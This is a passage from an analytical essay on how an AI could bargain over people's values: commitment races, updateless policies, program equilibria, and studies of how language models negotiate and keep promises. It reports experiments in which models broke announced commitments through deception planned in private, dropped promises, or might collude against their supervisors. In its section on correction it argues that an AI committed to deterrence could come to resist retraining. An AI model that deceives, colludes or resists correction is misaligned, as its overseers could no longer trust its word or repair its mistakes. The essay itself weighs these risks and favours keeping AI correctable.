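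Open-mindedness can be exploited. In one version of Chicken, Alice at first doesn't realize that crazy drivers exist. A normal driver who can predict her keeps going to make her think of them. If she then decides that she should have put the chance of a crazy driver above one in ten, she swerves and the normal driver wins. Strategic adopters of intransigent values could likewise pose as the first sincere holders of those values that the AI has met.

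Macé and colleagues also describe a version that returns to its old policy whenever changing it would let someone exploit the agent. They show that no version can always both avoid exploitation and follow the policy that its revised prior recommends. They prefer the exploitable version, because the other version can leave Alice heading for a crash with a driver she has good reason to think is crazy. That seems the right choice for an AI dealing with people, since otherwise the AI would ignore the community because someone else might imitate it.

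They leave open whether an agent should also be open-minded about its own values. A strictly updateless AI could have trouble even learning what its principals value. *Geometric UDT* (Abram Demski, 2025) shows this with a deliberately silly example. An AI thinks humans are equally likely to want puppies or rainbows, and it will find out which within three seconds of being switched on. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans want rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they want puppies.

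Finding out what humans want and making it is worth 95 on average. Now suppose that people who love rainbows care just as much about what the AI would have made if humans had loved puppies, and vice versa. Always making rainbows is then worth 200 if humans want rainbows and 0 if they want puppies, an average of 100, while finding out is still worth 95. The updateless AI therefore makes rainbows even after learning that humans want puppies.

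Demski proposes having the AI's hypotheses about human values bargain with one another. The reference point is what an ordinary agent would do after learning the truth, and the AI picks the policy that maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over it. In the example, no policy is better than that reference point for both hypotheses, so humans get what they want. A reader objected that if both hypotheses are indifferent to which world is real, rainbows are the right answer because they are easier to make. Demski replied that this would be right if people valued an even mixture of the two, but not if they have one true set of values and are unsure what it is.

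The method fails if one hypothesis is the exact opposite of another. No policy can do better than the reference point under both, so the product gives the AI no reason to prefer any improvement over the reference point. Cederborg found much the same problem with Pareto improvements among billions of people. Demski suggests that the AI might need to satisfy only a coalition of hypotheses that is very likely to include the true one.

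### Delaying commitments

The boomerang protocol deals with commitment races by giving the parties time to change their minds. They register their commitments with a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, which records when each arrived. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed period. Before then, each party submits a sealed decision about whether to withdraw its commitment, and anyone who discovers that decision early can cancel the commitment. Only the party that registered later can make its decision depend on the earlier party's decision.

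In a game of Chicken, Alice might register a commitment to drive straight, and Bob might do the same a second later, before he has seen hers. Normally they would crash. Under the protocol, Bob can submit a decision to withdraw his commitment if Alice doesn't withdraw hers, so she drives straight and he swerves. An additional rule lets them replace this outcome with one that is better for both. For example, they could both stop their cars, while Bob publicly admits that Alice is braver and pays her a little.

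If A and B both commit to a floor of 80 units, whoever committed second can now withdraw, leaving 90 units for the first and 10 for the second. If each is equally likely to be first, both expect 50 units, compared with 18 in the original game. But the protocol still rewards stubbornness, and it now rewards speed too. It also works only for commitments, because someone whose values have really changed can't withdraw them after learning they were second.

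The protocol also depends on people not making binding commitments elsewhere. For example, they could announce a decision publicly and have a trusted intermediary submit it, which would make the decision credible before the waiting period ended. Parties might also ignore the order of registration to gain a reputation for ruthlessness.

### Committing without looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a proposal from April 2025, starts from the idea that an AI can take as long as it likes to choose its commitments if it can be influenced only by commitments it knows about and doesn't model the other side first. Both sides then choose without knowing the other's commitments, and both know that demanding too much could lead to disaster.

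They might still ask for slightly too much, so each also commits to a graduated punishment. In the proposal's example, both want 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other gets above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each punishment increases the other side's shortfall, but the process soon settles, and both end up with 47%.

The extra punishment discourages gambling. Without it, someone could demand 70% in the hope that the other side had asked for only 30%. If the guess was wrong, they would still get as much as they would have by asking for less.

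Small mistakes do little damage under this rule, but large ones can destroy the whole pie. If both sides demand d% of the pie, each ends up with 200 − 3d percent, or nothing if that is negative. Demands of 60% leave each side with 20%, and demands of two thirds or more leave both with nothing. Two AIs that each thought 90 units was reasonable would get nothing. The proposal's author expected superintelligent AIs to guess each other's demands quite accurately.

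Within days, the author's confidence had fallen to 75%, partly because an AI might imagine the other side accurately by accident. On April 16 the author reported a more serious flaw. Some opponents are like "a rock with an ultimatum": they have made a demand and can no longer respond to anything. An AI could gain by adding an exception to its commitment, under which it gives in to any rock that became one without knowing about the exception. This would not encourage anyone to become a rock, because the exception excludes those who did so to benefit from it. But if AIs reason this way, those who become rocks without knowing that it will work do benefit, so the race could start again.

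The exception is attractive for value bargaining because, like the filter version of the cut-off date, it would spare the community, whose belief doesn't depend on the AI's policy. But it would also reward anyone who became stubborn without thinking about what the AI would do, or who could convincingly pretend to have done so.

A reader defended refusal on different grounds, arguing that refusing a rock's demand punishes the earlier decision to become a rock, even though the rock itself can't respond. If unfair bargainers regularly turned themselves into rocks and hid where they came from, others would begin to suspect every rock and refuse them all, and the trick would stop working. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* treats this as possibly the better explanation of why races could end fairly, but with less confidence than before that they would. The explanation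 relies on simple agents being influenced by how agents much more complex than themselves will respond to them. It also means treating the community as a suspect, since its floor looks the same as one that somebody adopted for gain and whose origin they then hid.

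## Whether an AI could make these defenses credible

Each of the five defenses can keep B from adopting a floor of 80 units only if B expects the AI to apply it. The designers must therefore settle the policy before people adapt to it. The AI must be able to find out whatever the policy depends on, such as people's motives, how long they have held their convictions, or their fair shares. It must also keep to the policy even when doing so makes the outcome worse, and people must be able to see in advance that it will.

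| Defense | Settled before people adapt | The AI can tell what it must | The AI keeps to it when costly | People can see that it will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Manipulation-resistant rule** | Easy: a change of values wins nothing, whenever it comes | Easy: a random dictatorship needs only one person's wishes | Hard: the draw may pick someone who wants to hurt others | Easy: anyone can read the rule and watch the draw |
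| **Terms fixed behind a veil** | Hard: the terms have to come before people know their values | Fair: equal shares need only a way to count units | Fair: the AI can hand out the shares, but losers will ask to reopen the terms | Fair: people can check equal shares, but not every exemption |
| **Cut-off date** | Fair: a past date works, except against people who saw the scheme coming | Hard: the AI needs old values or true motives | Fair: the AI can divide the units itself, but sincere converts will protest | Hard: outsiders can't check how the AI reconstructs someone's past |
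| **Refusing to reward stubbornness** | Hard: refusal can't deter anyone who committed first | Fair: the AI needs fair shares but not motives | Hard: a refusal can lose all 100 units | Hard: a 1% suspicion that the AI always gives in can make a demand pay |
| **Updateless bargaining** | Fair: the policy covers unforeseen cases, but others may commit earlier | Hard: the AI must estimate how many people refusal deters | Easy: later temptations don't change the policy | Hard: people must check how the AI reasons |

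The ratings for veils and cut-off dates assume that the AI already controls the units. If the AI needs B's consent, it gives up as much by keeping to these defenses as it would by keeping to a refusal.

### Proving a commitment with code

Others have to take a person's promise to refuse a demand on trust, but they can read a program to see what it will do. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then acts. If neither player could do better by submitting a different program, the two programs form a program equilibrium. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) formalize such games and verify their results with the proof checker Lean.

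Suppose A and B each submit a program that decides whether to stay flexible or insist on more than 80 units. Both submit this one:

*If the other program is identical to this one, stay flexible. Otherwise, insist.*

The programs match, so both stay flexible and each party gets 50 units. If B submits a different program, A's program insists. B then gets 10 units if its program stays flexible and nothing if it insists, both less than 50. The same holds for A, so the even split is now stable. It wasn't stable without the programs, because either party could have taken 90 units by insisting.

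*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the idea back to 1984, before it had its current name. The idea doesn't settle which deal the parties will reach. Duclaux and colleagues prove that any stable pair of definite actions in the original game remains stable when programs play the game. A program that always insists is therefore in equilibrium with one that always gives way, and B again gets 90 units.

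Matching programs word for word is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that C++ and Python versions of the same program would not match. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both would defect, as the players would have done without programs. In the 100-unit game, both would insist, which is the worst outcome for each.

A more robust program, DupocBot (short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), cooperates only if it can prove, in at most k characters, that the other program will cooperate with it. The AI researcher Andrew Critch and colleagues showed that if k is large enough, two copies of DupocBot find the proof and cooperate. This works even though it looks circular, since each copy cooperates only after proving that the other one does. Nobody can exploit DupocBot, because a valid proof guarantees that the other side will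 cooperate.

An AI that wants to deter B needs less than this, because only B has to read anything. A few lines of code could reject a demand for 90 units with 45% probability. B would also have to know that the AI was running those lines and that nobody could replace them.

### Why neural networks are harder to trust

A language model has no such lines. Its behavior comes from billions of numbers, called weights, set by training, and nobody can tell from them what the model will do in every situation. Two AIs could check that their weights were identical, but identical models can still act differently if their instructions differ. And B is a person, who would learn little from a match between two AIs about whether either will refuse.

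A program can also be run instead of read. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses programs that cooperate outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulate the other player and respond to what it does. Two such programs can set off a chain of simulations within simulations, which ends as soon as one of them cooperates outright. With ε at 5%, that takes 20 steps on average. The method works even on programs that are hard to interpret. With three players, though, each simulation can start two more, so their number grows rapidly unless the programs coordinate their random choices.

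B could likewise test a copy of the AI to check whether it accepts demands for 90 units less often than the 55.6% limit for random refusal. If it accepts 55%, B would need about 22,000 test runs to be 95% confident that the true rate was below the limit. If it accepts 50%, about 220 runs would be enough. A lower acceptance rate therefore makes the policy much easier to verify, but it also means refusing sincere holders more often. If the AI can tell a test from the real bargain, however, no number of tests would show what it will do in the real one.

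Duclaux and colleagues study programs that have only partial information about each other. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more information made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and led simulated evolution to select more of it. They see this as both a benefit and a danger, because AIs that can read each other may also collude against the people meant to supervise them. Readable code can also mislead. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs that read each other, and some of the resulting strategies were cooperative while others were deceptive.

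Designers could put the commitment in a short ordinary program and use the neural network only for judgments. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tried something similar with the surrogate goals described earlier. They wanted a model to treat a threat to burn money exactly as it would treat an equally expensive threat against its user. They tried telling the model to do this and training it on examples. They also tried a script that called the model three times, first to detect a threat to burn money, then to translate it into an ordinary threat, and finally to respond to the translation without seeing the original.

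In 101 scenarios, the script and the training worked about equally well, and both did much better than plain instructions. The script had the fewest side effects, but it guarantees the right response only if the model detects and translates every threat correctly. Similarly, a program that rejected demands above 50 units would still depend on the network to recognize a demand and work out its size.

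The models, from 2023 and 2024, reacted oddly to threats by default. Some seemed inclined never to give in, while even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as one to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. Oesterheld and colleagues had to write instructions to correct both tendencies before they could test their methods. They also stress that a surrogate goal works only if the person making the threat believes it is real, and their experiments did not test whether that person would.

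### How language models bargain

Language models have tended to concede. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade colored chips in groups of three, each knowing only what the chips were worth to them. Two language models from 2024 and a purpose-built statistical program played the same games in groups of their own. In the version with three colors, GPT-4o achieved 62% of the possible gains and people 59%. But people usually offered to swap similar numbers of chips, while the language models often offered more chips than they asked for. The statistical program demanded the most and gained the most, even though many of its offers were rejected.

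No group mixed people with models, so the study doesn't show how people would treat an AI that concedes. Qian and colleagues suggest that people might bargain more aggressively if they recognized such an AI, which is how its concessions would encourage people to adopt floors.

More recent models also do poorly against a stubborn opponent. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate to buy each of 128 products from another model four times. A buyer's score was the share of the available gain it captured, with zero for no deal and penalties for overspending. GPT-5.4 scored 0.40 against an ordinary seller, 0.38 against one that begged and 0.13 against one that insulted it. Against a seller instructed to refuse nearly every offer, it scored about zero. When it reached a deal with that seller, it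 captured 1.6% of the gain on average. In the 100-unit game, that would leave B with more than 98 units.

Liu and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, raising its score against an ordinary seller from 0.01 to 0.77. The model first learned to make very low offers, which led to deadlock. It then became more moderate, and finally learned to talk sellers down. It scored 0.12 against the stubborn seller, so although training made it firmer, the stubborn seller still captured most of the gain.

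This kind of training would not teach an AI to refuse B. A failed negotiation scored zero, so a small gain was better than none, and the seller the AI trained against never learned from its refusals. Such training rewards taking the last 10 units. To learn deterrence, the AI would have to face people who decide how stubborn to be after seeing how it treated others.

Knowing what the other side wants doesn't seem to be the main difficulty. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), models accurately worked out the other side's preferences, but this did not reliably get them better deals. Opening offers influenced the final agreement more than each side's preferences did, which also rewards extreme demands.

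How firmly a language model bargains depends on the model and its role. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared people and models on an index of how rigidly they held their positions. People scored between 0.64 and 0.72, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008 as a buyer, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.74 as a seller. Because firmness varies this much, developers could probably train a far more capable model to bargain firmly. But a firm AI is not necessarily fair, as GPT-4o-mini's score may illustrate.

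### Whether models keep their word

Models often fail to do what they have announced. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, put nine models in six one-shot games where each player had publicly announced an action. The models departed from their announced actions in 56.6% of scenarios, and when they did, most models usually didn't mention in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. However, the researchers had assigned the announcements and nothing in the games made them binding, so the result is a poor guide to how a model would treat a commitment of its own.

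In a companion study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five models played for ten rounds, with each model writing a private plan, making its own announcement and then acting. In groups of identical models, the rate of broken announcements ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.6 in one game to 98.6% for Llama 4 Maverick in another. Where the rates were highest, the private plan had usually included the deception from the start.

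Broken announcements were not always harmful. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama models kept announcing that they would order expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones, which left the group better off. But B can't rely on an announcement if the model that makes it then does the opposite. When groups included models from different developers, some models treated announcements as binding and others did not, and the resulting differences in payoffs lasted all ten rounds.

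Agents may also drop a promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested promises made in group chats. When they had no written policy to follow, three of the models dropped promises in 31% to 64% of runs, even though nobody had canceled them. *Empty Commitments* (2026) looks at promises an agent could never have kept, such as a promise to do something at a time when it will no longer be running. An AI that promises to refuse B next year may have the same problem, since a different version could be making the decision by then.

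Models are much better at reasoning about commitments than at keeping them. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Fable 5 correctly answered 98% of 407 questions about decisions involving copies of the model or accurate predictions of what it will do. According to Epoch AI, guessing would get 40% right. Updateless policies matter in such situations, so a lack of understanding is no longer the main obstacle.

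Consistency is a bigger problem. Cooper and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers fit together, for example whether it ever gave a higher probability to two things together than to one of them alone. Even the best models scored well below perfect. This matters because an updateless AI might concede in one conversation and refuse in another if its estimate of how many people it could deter had changed.

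Training can also change which decision theory a model favors. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on games against copies of itself. The training rewarded each answer for beating the average of its group, which favored betraying the copy. Afterwards, the model was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is correct. An agent that follows this theory considers only what its act will cause, so once B's floor is in place, the agent has no reason to turn down the last 10 units unless refusing would affect later bargains.

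The researchers designed the games to produce this effect, and they think it might be weaker in ordinary training or that developers could train it away. Still, an AI could lose its willingness to refuse as a side effect of training for something else. People would have to check that the AI was still willing to refuse before the next bargain.

### Detecting insincerity

The filter version of the cut-off date requires the AI to recognize strategic values. The closest evidence comes from research on detecting lies in text. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results for 3,653 automated classifiers from 25 years of research. The classifiers' average accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 50% for guessing, and those based on large language models did no better than older methods. Only about 12% of the research reports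 used fully verifiable statements, so the accuracy figure is uncertain.

A test this accurate seems good enough to replace random refusal. Suppose it makes both kinds of error equally often, and the AI gives 90 units to everyone who passes and nothing to anyone who fails. A strategic adopter would expect about 23 units, less than the 50 available without a floor. The community would keep its burial ground 74% of the time, compared with 55% under random refusal.

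But most of the people who failed the test could be innocent. If 100 of 1,000 people with uncompromising values had adopted them strategically, the test would catch 74 of those 100 and wrongly accuse 230 of the 900 sincere holders, so about three quarters of the people who lost everything would be innocent.

The test would also have to work on people trying to beat it. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* that a language model could rewrite false statements so that a classifier judged them truthful. Anyone who wanted to adopt a floor could use a language model in the same way.

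A far stronger AI might do much better, especially if it could examine people's lives or brains as well as their words. The ceiling that Loconte and colleagues found applies to text and to current research methods. But if people's values had really changed, the AI would have to find out why, which is harder than catching a lie about what they value.

### Who can overrule the AI

Even if an AI would never give in, its commitment is only as firm as that of the people who can retrain it. B could still get 90 units by persuading its developers or a government to change the AI's instructions.

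A chance that developers will overrule a refusal tempts B just as much as an equal chance that the AI always gives in. The AI can make up for a known tendency to overrule by refusing more often. If everyone knows that the developers overrule 20% of refusals, the AI can accept 44% of demands for 90 units and still deter B. But if they overrule more than about 56%, the AI can't deter B even by always refusing.

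Developers are also most likely to give in when the stakes are highest. Few governments would let a random number generator destroy everything their citizens stood to gain, and B can foresee this. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, two of the more capable models dropped a promise they had made to someone else in 97% and 100% of runs when a manager told them to, usually without asking anyone first. A written policy made them check more often and raised the share of cases they handled correctly from 35% to 63% for one model and from 50% to 81% for the other. Many people want an AI to follow a manager's instructions, but that obedience also makes its promises easy to cancel.

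An AI that nobody could overrule would make these defenses credible, but nobody could correct its mistakes either. Its designers might have chosen the wrong cut-off date, or assumed that everyone with a hard value had adopted it strategically. The community would then lose its burial ground even after everyone else agreed that it should keep it. The experiments so far give little reason to think that designers would get these choices right the first time.

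An AI that is good at refusing might also resist correction, even if no one intended that. Developers who want to retrain it because a refusal has become too damaging would look to the AI much like B, who also wants it to abandon its policy. If the AI lets them retrain it, people can get around its policy by pressuring the developers. An AI that took deterrence seriously enough would see this as a reason to prevent retraining.

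It also matters who would correct the AI. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanatics are certain they are right, resist further reflection and want to make their present values permanent. An AI that accepts corrections would accept theirs if they came to power. But if they controlled the AI from the start, correcting it later might be the only way to keep their values from becoming permanent.

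Designers could try to make the AI correctable without making it useful to B. Yudkowsky's three-stage check, for example, lets the project's contributors reject a result but not amend it, so none of them can use the check to obtain 90 units. For later corrections, the designers could require a long delay and the consent of several independent bodies, and allow changes only to general rules. This would make it harder for B to win a special exception during a dispute. It would also slow help for the community, whose case may be the kind of exception that the designers forgot.

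Keeping the AI correctable seems more important than perfect deterrence, at least while people understand these systems so poorly. That favors defenses that don't require the AI to destroy anything. If it can give B 50 units and let A keep the rest, developers will feel less pressure to overrule it, and a mistake will be easier to repair.

### Holding out over the choice of scheme

B can also hold out before the AI exists. Suppose that A and B must both agree on its bargaining rule, and that without an agreement there will be no AI and no units. A proposes fixed equal shares, but B rejects every rule that would give B less than 90 units. As in the original game, A does better to accept 10 units than to get nothing. B then doesn't need a floor inside the scheme, because the rule itself guarantees B 90 units.

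B's power depends on whether the others could go ahead without its consent. If they would succeed with probability w and would still give each party 50 units, A expects 50w units from turning B down. That is more than the 10 it would get by accepting if w is above 20%. If B demanded 99 units, A should refuse as long as w was above 2%. At this stage, a party's ability to stop the project matters more than its sincerity or size, so a government that controls the necessary computer chips could hold out for a great deal, but a small community with a burial ground probably could not.

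Giving everyone a veto protects the weak but makes agreement less likely, even if nobody is intransigent. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had language models represent three groups. One representative put a single plan to a vote, and if it failed, each group got a fixed fallback payoff. The groups' interests conflicted in 12 games, each played twice under each voting rule. Under majority voting, 15 of 24 plans passed, and each of those 15 left one group worse off than the fallback. When all three had to agree, two of 24 passed, and both benefited everyone.

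In a later experiment with 60 games, the representative at risk of a loss always began by asking for a plan that would benefit all three groups. The proposer seldom offered one, and only six games ended in such an agreement. In one of the failures, the fallback gave the groups 41, 42 and 42 points. The second representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, but the first offered 77, 33 and 71, and the second vetoed it. Showing proposers how many groups would gain from each plan raised the number of agreements to 31.

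With or without this help, the representatives approved all 37 plans that helped everyone, and the losing side blocked all 83 that would have hurt it. But each representative had only one final vote, so none could gain by blocking a good plan and waiting for a better one, as B would.

Some of the people who hold out will be sincere. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanatics tend to see compromise as betrayal and to bargain by hostile means. In its survey of 1,084 people, 11% to 25% of respondents, depending on the country, both said that if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish evildoers forever, and gave consistent answers to two related questions. Most of them could not block an AI project, but a government that shared their view might.

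Most of the five defenses don't stop B from blocking the project. A strategyproof rule applies only once people have agreed to use it. A cut-off date disregards new values, but B can block the project over old values or over none in particular. Terms chosen behind an imaginary veil of ignorance may persuade fair-minded people, but they don't remove anyone's veto.

A real agreement can help if the parties make it early enough. Forethought's argument for early deals applies to choosing a scheme as well as to dividing resources, because governments that don't yet know who will be able to block the project have a reason to limit everyone's power to block it. They would also have to keep to the agreement once they found out.

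Refusal can cover this case too, but the other governments and companies would themselves have to refuse, before they had an AI to make their commitments credible. They might make secret exceptions, as the United States did when it officially refused to pay ransoms.

An updateless AI could in principle discourage people from holding out even before it was built, by giving less to those who had delayed it for gain. This would work only if people could predict such a policy years in advance and believed that the AI's builders would allow it. The AI would also have to distinguish people who held out for a larger share from people who thought the scheme was dangerous. The risk that it might punish both would be a good reason to oppose building it.
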